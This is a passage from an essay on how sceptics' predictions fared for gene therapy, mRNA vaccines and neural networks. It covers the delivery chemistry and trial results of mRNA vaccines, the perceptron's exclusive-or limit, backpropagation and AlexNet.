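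Cancer is the main exception. In CAR-T therapy, which developed from the method Anderson used in 1990, doctors take a patient's own T cells and add a gene that makes them attack the cancer. The FDA approved the first two CAR-T therapies in 2017, and tens of thousands of people with blood cancers have now received one. The therapies have mostly not worked against solid tumours, which are far more common.

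Cystic fibrosis, by contrast, still has no licensed gene therapy. In 1993 researchers put an adenovirus vector into the noses of three patients and thought they saw an improvement, but they could not detect the gene's product. The review *Cystic Fibrosis Gene Therapy* describes a later study of twelve patients that found no correction of the defect. Pills that repair the faulty protein now treat most patients. Orkin and Motulsky had warned that excitement about genes could distract people from finding drugs like these.

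People have continued to overpromise on gene therapy since the field recovered. Science News repeated a forecast from American and European regulators that each would approve 10 to 20 gene and cell therapies a year by 2025. American regulators approved fewer than ten that year.

One of the four claims set out earlier was that the technology would never work, and none of the critics named here is on record as saying that about gene therapy. Anyone who did say so was wrong, but Varmus, Orkin and Motulsky all expected it to work eventually or wanted the research to continue, so they are not examples of experts writing off a technology.

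Critics of the *method* were mostly right. The vectors of 1995 were inadequate, and no adenovirus treatment for an inherited disease has reached the market. But the FDA licensed an adenovirus treatment for bladder cancer in 2022, and Europe licensed Strimvelis for ADA deficiency in 2016. Strimvelis came out of Roncarolo's trial and uses an old-style retrovirus. *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles* reports that one Strimvelis patient has since developed leukaemia.

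People who doubted that gene therapy would work *soon* were right. Luxturna came 27 years after Anderson's trial and 22 years after the panel's report, so a patient who heard in 1990 that a cure was near would have been wrong to plan around it.

The critics were almost entirely right that gene therapy had been exaggerated, but their record on funding is mixed. The panel wanted the NIH to keep funding the field, with a focus on vectors and basic biology, and better vectors are a large part of why the field later recovered. The witnesses who opposed any funding were right about many of the trials, but if the NIH had followed their advice, it might have cut off the vector research as well.

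## Messenger RNA vaccines before and after 2020

A cell stores its genes as DNA in its nucleus. To make a protein, it copies the gene for that protein into a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA), which leaves the nucleus and passes through the machinery that builds proteins. The cell then breaks the strand down, usually within hours or days. An mRNA vaccine supplies a strand with instructions for making a piece of a virus. The vaccinated person's cells make the piece, and the immune system learns to attack it. The cells soon break down this strand too, and unlike the retroviruses that caused leukaemia in the Paris trial, it doesn't insert itself into the person's DNA.

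mRNA appeals to manufacturers because one process can make almost any vaccine. Most flu vaccine still starts with virus grown in hens' eggs, and each new strain may grow well or badly. To make a new mRNA vaccine, a factory only has to change the sequence of the strand.

For decades, though, RNA looked poorly suited to injection. Enzymes in blood and skin quickly destroy bare strands, and cell membranes mostly keep RNA out because it is large and negatively charged. Any RNA that does get in can trigger an immune response, because many viruses, including coronaviruses, carry their genes as RNA. Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, explains that sensors called Toll-like receptors detect foreign RNA, and that the cell may respond by destroying the strand and shutting down protein production, which an mRNA vaccine depends on.

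### From liposomes to the first vaccines

Researchers began working on how to deliver mRNA into cells in 1978, packing natural mRNA into liposomes, tiny bubbles of fat that shield their contents and can merge with a cell's membrane. In one of these experiments, described in the review *mRNA-based therapies*, human cancer cells took up mRNA for a protein related to globin, part of the haemoglobin in blood, and made the protein. Few people saw this as a potential medicine. One reason, according to Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA*, was that nobody could yet manufacture mRNA in a laboratory. Researchers learned to do so in 1984, using an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria to copy DNA into RNA. They injected the product into frog eggs, which used it to make protein as they do with their own mRNA.

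Robert Malone, a graduate student at the Salk Institute in California, combined the two methods in late 1987. He made mRNA for luciferase, the enzyme that lets fireflies glow, so that he could measure how much protein the cells produced by how much light they gave off. He used a new kind of liposome from the biochemist Philip Felgner. These liposomes carried a positive charge, which helped them hold the negatively charged RNA, according to UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021). The method worked reliably in cultured mouse cells, and Malone published it in 1989 with Felgner, who worked at Vical, a young company in San Diego.

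Jon Wolff of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues then injected mRNA into the thigh muscles of live mice. Some mice got bare mRNA, without liposomes. According to the review *Recruiting In Vitro Transcribed mRNA against Cancer Immunotherapy*, they were originally only a control, to show what happened without a delivery system. Their muscles made the protein anyway. But Wolff's team had also injected bare DNA carrying the same genes, and its effect lasted at least two months, while the mRNA's faded within days. Anyone starting a company based on one of the two had good reason to choose DNA, which is also cheaper and far easier to store.

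Other animal experiments followed. In 1992 researchers injected mRNA into the brains of rats that could not make the hormone vasopressin, and the rats' symptoms eased for several days. A year later a French team put mRNA for an influenza protein into liposomes and injected it into mice, which produced immune cells able to kill infected cells. By 1996 Eli Gilboa's laboratory at Duke University was loading mRNA into immune cells to turn them against tumours.

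None of this persuaded industry. The review *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines* reports that most companies working on mRNA vaccines moved their money elsewhere in the 1990s because stable mRNA in liposomes cost too much to make. Merck, which had a partnership with Vical, tested mRNA against influenza in mice and then switched to DNA. DNA vaccines have since performed poorly in people. The companies were right that mRNA was impractical in 1993, but most of them backed an alternative that turned out worse.

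Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on mRNA through these years and repeatedly failed to win grants for it. In 1995 the university demoted her. She stayed on at lower pay and depended on colleagues for laboratory space. Her case is now a well-known example of experts failing to see a good idea, but the reviewers who turned her down had reason to doubt it. Lab-made mRNA inflamed tissue, and nobody knew why some RNA did this and some didn't.

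### How altered RNA avoids the alarm

Karikó met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a photocopier at Penn in the late 1990s. Weissman wanted a vaccine against HIV, and Karikó offered to make the mRNA. When they added it to dendritic cells, which detect signs of infection in the body, the cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals. But transfer RNA, a natural type of RNA that carries the parts for building proteins, caused no reaction.

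Karikó and Weissman found their clue in the chemical differences between transfer RNA and laboratory RNA. RNA is made from four kinds of building block, and cells chemically alter many of the blocks after making a strand. Transfer RNA from mammals has many of these alterations, bacterial RNA has few, and laboratory RNA has none. Karikó and Weissman guessed that the immune system recognises foreign RNA by its missing alterations. They made strands with pseudouridine in place of uridine, one of the four blocks. Pseudouridine has the same atoms as uridine, joined in a slightly different place, and the cell's machinery reads it as the same letter. In 2005 they reported that RNA altered in this way did not trigger the Toll-like receptors.

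Three years later they found that the altered strands were also more stable and yielded more protein, as Casadevall describes. Both of the main covid vaccines replace every uridine with a close relative of pseudouridine.

The 2005 paper attracted little attention at first. *Nature* had turned it down, and companies took years to license the patent in earnest. Karikó left Penn in 2013 for BioNTech, then a little-known German company, and shared the Nobel Prize with Weissman in 2023.

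### Fat particles that release their cargo

Altering the RNA dealt with the immune reaction, but the RNA still had to get into cells. Felgner's liposomes worked in a dish, but their fats always carry a positive charge, and such fats tend to be toxic in animals. Chemists working with Pieter Cullis in Vancouver developed fats whose charge depends on acidity. Manufacturers mix these fats with RNA in acid, where the fats are positive and bind to the RNA. In the bloodstream, the fats are close to neutral and do little harm. When a cell swallows the particle, it ends up in a small acidic compartment, where the fats become positive again, disrupt the compartment's membrane, and release the RNA into the cell. The finished product, a lipid nanoparticle, also contains cholesterol and two other fats that hold it together and stop particles from clumping.

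Cullis and his colleagues were mainly interested in a different drug, short pieces of RNA that switch genes off. The first medicine to deliver such RNA in fat particles, Onpattro, treats a rare nerve disease, and American regulators approved it in 2018. So mRNA researchers got a delivery system that others had spent two decades and a lot of money perfecting, just in time for the 2020 vaccines. Casadevall calls fat particles perhaps the most underrated contribution to the vaccines, and traces them back to a 1965 paper on how fats assemble themselves into bubbles.

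Two small rabies vaccine trials by CureVac, a German company founded in 2000 that used unaltered RNA, show how much lipid nanoparticles reduced the dose needed. The first trial, which began in 2013, was the earliest human test of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease. CureVac stabilised the RNA with a simple protein and gave 101 volunteers between 80 and 640 micrograms per dose. Injection with an ordinary needle produced a detectable response in only one person. A needle-free device that fires liquid through the skin worked better, and about 70% of people who received the vaccine into the skin this way reached the target antibody level. CureVac then put its rabies RNA into lipid nanoparticles. Two doses of 1 or 2 micrograms were now enough for everyone to reach the target, although 5 micrograms caused too many side effects. The nanoparticles had cut the necessary dose at least fortyfold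 without any change to the RNA's building blocks.

### Moderna's money and its doubters

Moderna, founded in Massachusetts in 2010, built its business on altered mRNA and was never short of money. AstraZeneca paid it $240 million in 2013, before Moderna had tested anything in a person. When Moderna first sold shares to the public in December 2018, it raised about $600 million, then a record for a biotechnology company. Investors valued it at roughly $7.5 billion, although it had no product on sale or in a final-stage trial.

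The pitch for mRNA was much broader than vaccines. If it could make a patient's cells produce any protein, it could in principle replace the missing protein in hundreds of inherited diseases. Moderna published little, so outsiders couldn't check how close it was to doing this, and many doubted it. In 2017 the health news site STAT supported those doubts by reporting that the company had put off its first planned treatment of this kind, for a rare liver disorder, because the repeated doses it required looked too dangerous in animals.

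Vaccines are a much easier use of mRNA than replacing a missing enzyme. A patient who lacks an enzyme needs doses for life, and any harm from the particles that carry the mRNA can add up. A vaccine takes one or two small doses, and a mild immune reaction to the particles may even help, since a vaccine is meant to provoke the immune system. Moderna moved towards vaccines for this reason, and sceptics correctly saw the move as a retreat.

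Early human trials had modest results. Moderna tested vaccines against two strains of bird flu in about 350 healthy adults and found antibodies in most of those given the more effective doses. Results in cancer were worse. In 2017 a CureVac vaccine failed to prolong the lives of men with prostate cancer. That year Argos Therapeutics, a company built on Gilboa's method, also stopped a trial in 462 people with advanced kidney cancer because it had little chance of success. Argos went bankrupt the next year. By the end of 2019 no mRNA vaccine had been shown to prevent disease in people, though nobody had run a trial large enough to find out.

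### The trials of 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer nine weeks later, and BioNTech, which had joined with Pfizer, began its own tests in April. Both companies targeted the spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, and altered it slightly to lock it into the shape it has before entry. This design came from research on earlier coronaviruses, not from work on mRNA. Casadevall notes that work on a chicken coronavirus in the 1980s had shown that antibodies to the spike could block infection.

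The two large trials worked in the same way. Researchers randomly gave each volunteer either two doses of vaccine or two of a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the staff assessing them knew which. Then everyone went about their lives, and the researchers counted who fell ill with covid. Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with vaccine ÷ rate of illness with placebo).

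Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people in their trial. From a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19. The groups were almost the same size, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people and counted cases from two weeks after the second dose. It found 11 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1%. All 30 severe cases in Moderna's trial were in the placebo group.

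These results are too lopsided to be due to chance. The trials were too short to show how long protection would last, and because they measured illness, they couldn't show whether vaccinated people could still pass on the virus. Both limits became important when protection against infection faded within months and new variants spread, although protection against severe disease held up better.

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. No country had approved an mRNA vaccine before, according to the magazine article *How mRNA Technology Could Change the World*. The pandemic accounts for much of the speed. So many people were catching covid that the trials gathered enough cases in months, and governments took over the financial risk. The American government paid nearly $1 billion towards Moderna's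 development costs and ordered $1.5 billion worth of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

### The vaccine with unaltered RNA

CureVac had been working on mRNA longer than either company, and its covid vaccine entered a large trial at the end of 2020. The vaccine encoded the same locked spike and used lipid particles licensed from the Canadian firm that supplied BioNTech, but its RNA was unaltered. The final result, in mid-2021, was about 48% efficacy, too low to compete, and CureVac withdrew its application for approval that October.

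| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna | CureVac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | altered | altered | unaltered |
| RNA per dose (micrograms) | 30 | 100 | 12 |
| People randomly assigned | 43,548 | 30,420 | 39,680 |
| Cases with vaccine | 8 | 11 | 83 |
| Cases with placebo | 162 | 185 | 145 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% | 48% |

This suggests that Karikó and Weissman's discovery made the difference. People often cite it as proof, but the three trials differed in other ways. CureVac ran its trial later, when variants caused most of the cases and the original virus caused only about 3% of those sequenced. The variants can't be the whole explanation, because the other two vaccines still protected most people against the ones common at the time.

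The effect of the dose is harder to separate from that of the chemistry. CureVac's vaccine might have failed because it contained too little RNA, less than half as much as Pfizer's and about an eighth as much as Moderna's. But CureVac had kept the dose low because higher doses caused too many side effects, as they had in its second rabies trial, and RNA that itself triggers an immune reaction would be expected to cause such side effects. On this reading, the unaltered building blocks caused the failure indirectly, by limiting how much vaccine a person could tolerate.

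Other evidence suggests that unaltered RNA can do better than it did in this trial. CureVac redesigned the ends of the strand, which control how much protein a cell makes from it, and the new version raised about as many virus-blocking antibodies in monkeys as Pfizer's vaccine did. In 2023 Japan licensed a covid vaccine by Arcturus that uses unaltered RNA, copies that RNA inside the cell, and works at 5 micrograms. But when BioNTech put four candidates into early trials in April 2020, one of them with unaltered RNA, it went ahead with an altered one. CureVac also moved to altered RNA for its later covid and flu vaccines. So the alteration probably made a large difference to the 2020 vaccines, though nobody can say how much of the 47-percentage-point gap between CureVac and Pfizer was due to it.

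### Neglected or crashed

In the 1990s, mRNA vaccines suffered from neglect rather than a crash like gene therapy's. Few people expected much from the technology, so few funded it. Gene therapy had hundreds of trials, promises of a huge market and a celebrity scientist before a patient's death caused its crash. Companies also left mRNA vaccines, which is a measurable fall, but they were abandoning a few mouse experiments that the public had never heard of. They stopped because of the cost of manufacture. No prominent promise had failed and no patient had been harmed.

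There was no crash in the 2010s either. Moderna was heavily hyped and there were real failures in cancer, but people kept investing, and the record share sale came a year after the worst news. The nearest thing to a crash came after the vaccines had worked. Moderna's sales fell from over $18 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024 as demand for covid vaccines shrank, and its share price lost more than 90% from its 2021 peak.

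A crash and a period of neglect are different kinds of evidence. After a crash, sceptics can point to results, because people have usually tried the technology seriously and seen it fail. A neglected field may have hardly any results. New ideas are also normally neglected, whether they are good or bad. If about the same share of eventual successes and eventual failures go through years of neglect, then by the rule for updating odds given earlier, learning that an idea was neglected should barely change anyone's estimate of its chances. Karikó's story is a good reason to distrust grant committees' judgement of obscure work, but it gives no reason to believe in a technology that governments and investors already fund heavily.

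This weakens one of the three examples in the reply to the AI sceptic, because mRNA vaccines were oversold only late and never crashed before they worked. They support a different claim, that a heavily promoted company with little published evidence can turn out to have a technology that works. Moderna is a fair example, although all of its licensed products so far are vaccines and the broader promise of replacing missing proteins remains unfulfilled.

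### The position in 2025 and 2026

The United States, which had paid for much of the work, began to withdraw its support in 2025. In May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for a Moderna vaccine against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few contracts in their final stages continue and did not cut mRNA research elsewhere in the department.

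Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He was partly right about infection, since vaccinated people do catch covid, often within months. But covid vaccines are mainly meant to prevent hospitalisation and death, and they have done that well. CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective* reports that a 2026 review found substantial benefits and few serious side effects. The best-established serious side effect is heart inflammation, which is rare and mostly affects young men. The funding cut would therefore be a poor example of a technology losing support because it had failed.

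Kennedy's claim about flu held up less well. In August 2026 his own department's FDA licensed the first mRNA flu vaccine, Moderna's mFlusiva, for people aged 50 and over. The agency had at first refused to review the application but reversed itself a week later, according to Cameron's *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*. In a large trial the vaccine was about 27% more effective than a standard shot, meaning that about 73 people caught flu after Moderna's vaccine for every 100 who did after the standard one. That is a useful gain, though far from the 95% reported for the Covid vaccines in 2020. The FDA also required another trial in people over 65.

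Speed may turn out to matter more than the 27%. Manufacturers of conventional flu vaccine have to choose their strains about six months before the season and sometimes guess wrong, while Moderna needs only two to three months. Experts quoted in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* cautioned against reading the approval as a sign that the government had changed its position.

mRNA vaccines have not worked as well against every virus. Casadevall wrote in 2021 that the covid result implied mRNA could work against any pathogen with a protein that provokes protective immunity. In October 2025 Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common infection that can harm unborn babies, failed in a trial of about 7,500 women, with an efficacy between 6% and 23%. The mRNA produced the viral proteins, but the immune response to them was evidently not enough to stop the infection, and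 a better delivery system wouldn't have helped.

Much of the field originally targeted cancer, and the first convincing result against it came in October 2026. Intismeran, from Moderna and Merck, is a vaccine made separately for each patient. The companies sequence the patient's tumour, pick up to 34 mutated proteins that healthy cells lack, and encode them in mRNA so that the immune system will attack any cancer cells left after surgery. The trial enrolled 1,137 people who were at high risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, returning after surgery. All received Keytruda, a standard drug that stops tumours from holding back the immune system, and two-thirds also received the vaccine.

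After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 70.0% of the other group, according to OncLive's *Adjuvant Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Improves RFS and DMFS in Melanoma* (2026). Over the whole follow-up, the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. The timing of the benefit fits the idea that the vaccine caused it. Each vaccine took time to make, so patients got their first dose a median of 64 days after joining, and the two groups did equally well for the first six months. After that, the risk was 58% lower in the vaccine group. Too few patients have died to show reliably whether the vaccine helps them live longer.

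ESMO's *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised mRNA-based neoantigen therapy* calls the result the first of its kind. Moderna's shares had nearly quadrupled since August, when Merck and Moderna announced success without giving figures, but they fell more than 17% on the day the figures leaked, according to the Reuters report *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*, published by KSL. One analyst said melanoma was supposed to be the best case. Trials in lung, bladder and kidney cancer are under way, and Moderna hopes to start selling the melanoma vaccine in 2027.

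### How the sceptics did

Anyone who thought mRNA would *never* work as a medicine was wrong, but it is unclear how many people thought so. *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases* (Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead, 2021) describes mRNA vaccines as having begun as a "scepticism-inducing idea", but Weissman had faced that scepticism himself. The companies that left the field in the 1990s had a narrower objection, that the product would cost too much to make.

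Doubts about the *method* were well founded. In 1990, researchers either injected bare RNA into muscle or packaged it in permanently charged liposomes, and in both cases the RNA's building blocks were unaltered. The 2020 vaccines used neither method, and in CureVac's first rabies trial, an older approach did little when the vaccine was given with an ordinary needle. The doubters who thought Moderna's particles were too harsh for lifelong treatment have not yet been proved wrong.

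People who said mRNA vaccines would not work soon were right for decades. Karikó (2025), in *Developing mRNA for therapy*, counts sixty years from the discovery of mRNA to the first product with full American approval, and Wolff's mouse experiments came thirty years before the covid vaccines. A bet that no mRNA vaccine would be in use within two years would have won in any year from 1990 to 2018 but lost at the end of 2019, and nothing in the previous decades would have warned the person making it. Even in the spring of 2020, many vaccine experts thought eighteen months was an optimistic timeline for a vaccine.

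Critics who called the promises *exaggerated* were right about Moderna, at least about how soon it could replace missing proteins. The sceptics judged funding poorly. Karikó's grants would have cost very little, and the research they would have paid for contributed to vaccines that saved a great many lives. The companies' decision is easier to defend on commercial grounds. *Who Should Get the Nobel Prize For mRNA Covid Vaccine Development?* (Low, 2021) reprints a history by the journalist Elie Dolgin, who points out that the basic patents Vical's researchers filed in 1989 lasted only seventeen years after being granted. They had expired by the time anyone had a vaccine to sell.

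## Neural networks and the AI winters

Neural networks fit the pattern of hype, crash and delivery better than mRNA vaccines do, and experts came closer to writing them off than to writing off gene therapy. But people often confuse the history of neural networks with that of AI as a whole, which a rival technology dominated for decades.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, the first famous neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s with US Navy funding. His Mark I machine had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's article "Between the Booms" in *Communications of the ACM*.

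A weight is a number that sets how much an input counts for or against an answer. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1969) illustrate this in *Perceptrons* with pebbles on a seesaw. Each pebble counts in proportion to its distance from the pivot, pebbles on the left count as negative, and the seesaw tips to the right if the total is above zero.

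To train a perceptron, an operator shows it examples and supplies the right answers, and the machine adjusts its weights, so nobody has to write down what a square looks like. Nagy (2011) points out that companies were already selling machines that read printed characters, but the Mark I was new because it learned to do so. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a small perceptron, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time about a shape from its training and 85% of the time about a new one.

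Rosenblatt's article introduced the perceptron as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that it could, in principle, read handwriting and obey spoken commands. Later versions might translate speech, write abstracts of library documents, land aircraft and describe other worlds to the people exploring them. But he warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that practical applications were not close, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

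Newspaper readers got a less cautious version. According to The Conversation, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected machines able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a very similar claim, about conscious brains built on an assembly line, to Rosenblatt himself.

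Perhaps a hundred groups took up the idea. By 1969, Minsky and Papert judged their results "generally disappointing". The machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger seldom helped much.

### The exclusive-or problem

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both trained as mathematicians, wanted to prove what perceptrons could and could not do. The standard example of a limit is "exclusive or", in which a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, must switch on only when exactly one of them is 1.

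Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit switches on when its total is greater than *t*, so it has to satisfy four conditions:

1. Both inputs are 0, and the unit stays off: 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Only the first input is 1, and the unit switches on: *a* > *t*.
3. Only the second input is 1, and the unit switches on: *b* > *t*.
4. Both inputs are 1, and the unit stays off: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

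Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. The first condition means that *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t*. Therefore *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

A single unit can only add up evidence, so if either input alone is enough to switch it on, both together must be enough too.

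Minsky and Papert used much the same reasoning on a more practical task, deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece. They considered perceptrons in which each detector covers only a small patch of the drawing. Suppose a long drawing is in two pieces, and a change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave it in two pieces. Each change alone must push the total above the threshold for the perceptron to classify the result correctly. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing with both changes as one piece.

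A network can compute exclusive or if it has a second layer of units between the inputs and the output. These are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is 1 (weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5). Another switches on only if both inputs are 1 (weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5). The output unit has a weight of 1 for the first hidden unit, a weight of −1 for the second, and a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on only if exactly one input is 1.

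| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Researchers in 1969 knew that hidden layers could do this but didn't know how to train them. When a perceptron with one layer of weights gives a wrong answer, the operator can tell which way each weight should move. With a hidden layer, the operator knows the correct output but not what the hidden units should have done.

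Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a good way around this. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, because in the same passage they called testing their judgment an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in multilayer networks.

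Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought perceptrons were taking money and effort that belonged elsewhere. He adds that more than half the book was about what perceptrons *can* do. In his view, AI researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they assumed that a study of one kind of network applied to every kind. He also concedes that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were central to the subject.

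*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) argues that technical superiority cannot explain who won this dispute, because the two sides were disputing which approach was superior. On this view, the winners had more allies and resources, and their success then made the losing side look less and less plausible. This view has some support, since the rival approach to AI had far better access to military money. But neural networks also had a real technical problem, and by Minsky and Papert's account, the experiments were already disappointing before their book came out.

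IISc's *The Perceptron* (2026) says Rosenblatt's death in 1971 set the field back further. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the most widely used AI textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. These textbooks are good evidence that the reputation of neural networks had crashed, because they date from that period, before anyone knew the networks would later work.

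### How backpropagation trains a hidden layer

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train hidden layers using backpropagation in a 1986 paper in *Nature*. Others had found the basic idea earlier, but this paper made it popular, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

The method needs a slightly different kind of unit. A perceptron's unit is either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer and gives no hint about which way to go. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly, so that every small change to a weight has some small effect. Training then goes like this:

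1. Show the network an example and calculate the output of each layer in turn, from first to last.
2. Compare the final output with the right answer to get the error.
3. For each weight in the last layer, calculate how much the error would rise or fall if the weight were slightly larger. This quantity is the weight's gradient.
4. Go back one layer. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds into, so use the results for those units to work out the gradients of the hidden unit's own weights. Repeat until the first layer.
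5. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and start again with another example.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies effects along a path. Suppose that raising a weight by 0.001 raises a hidden unit's output by 0.002, and that each 0.001 rise in that output lowers the error by 0.003. Then raising the weight by 0.001 lowers the error by 0.006. A single backward pass finds the gradients for a million weights with roughly the computation needed to run the network a few times. Testing the weights one at a time would take about a million runs for every example.

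A small network trained this way learned the exclusive-or function after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. Two years after the *Nature* paper, he still thought that reports of powerful new networks were seriously exaggerated and that attempts to use them in practice were misguided.

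His doubts were sensible. Backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights, or to find good ones in a reasonable time, and success on a problem with four possible inputs is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

### Check readers and a second decline

The first big practical success came within a decade of Papert's essay. From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs used examples from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits. Yann LeCun, who joined them in 1988, developed the convolutional network, in which a small detector slides across the image and applies the same weights everywhere. The network therefore has far fewer weights to learn and can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. In 1996, the company NCR built the Bell Labs technology into its commercial check-reading machines. At one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of checks deposited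 in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI.

The first application Rosenblatt listed in 1958 was reading print and script, and 38 years later banks were paying for machines that did it. This fulfilled only a narrow part of the original promise, but it means neural networks were doing useful work before 2012.

Even so, most researchers lost interest again. Networks that could read digits did badly on larger and more complicated images. Many researchers switched to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training one always finds that boundary, while the result of training a neural network depends partly on its random starting weights. By 2008, the AI course at Princeton gave at least one student the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

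Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* attributes this second decline to a 1988 attack by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince on neural networks as an account of how children learn language. The dates don't fit very well, because Haigh, who studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s, recalls that neural networks were new and exciting then and that the university moved them into its main AI courses soon afterwards. Poor results on harder images and a more predictable competing method seem a more likely cause.

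The second decline was also milder than the first. Textbooks still covered neural networks, though only as one chapter among many, and groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept improving them. There are no good figures for how far funding or the number of researchers fell, so it is unclear whether this was a crash or just a long period out of fashion.

### What changed in 2012

LeCun's networks of the 1990s lacked two things, the first of which was data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out in 2007 to collect labelled pictures of nearly every kind of object people encounter. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and many colleagues doubted that existing programs would learn anything from so many images. Students would have needed more than 18 years to do the labelling. Li instead hired people around the world through Amazon's Mechanical Turk,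 a website for small paid tasks, and finished in about two years. The collection, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

The other was computing power. Graphics processors, the chips that draw video games, contain hundreds of small calculating units that work at the same time. They suit backpropagation, which consists mostly of simple sums that can run side by side. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other kinds of calculation. Nvidia had not designed CUDA for neural networks, and investors disliked the expense.

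Li also ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network called AlexNet. They had trained it on two gaming cards, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Each program could make five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

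AlexNet's design was much like that of LeCun's 1998 network, but with eight layers instead of seven and 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 60,000. Edge credits faster processors rather than fundamentally new insights, which is mostly right but leaves out some better ways of training. In many older networks, each unit's output followed an S-shaped curve whose slope was never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, and the product of eight of them is at most about 1/65,000, so the early layers could learn extremely slowly. AlexNet's units passed on any positive total and output zero otherwise, which gives a slope of one whenever a unit is active. Hinton's team also randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training, which made it harder for the network to memorise individual pictures.

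Almost every entrant used a neural network the following year. By 2017 many had error rates of about 5%, and the organisers ended the contest.

As of late 2026, far larger neural networks write software, carry out tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use them.

### Whether there were two AI winters

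People usually tell the history of neural networks as part of a larger one, in which AI as a whole went through two "winters", periods of reduced funding and interest. The Conversation starts the first in 1974, after what it calls the perceived failure of the perceptron, and the second in 1987. But most AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons with them, and were not working on neural networks. Today's AI did not develop from those symbolic programs, so the two winters were not a case of one technology failing and recovering twice.

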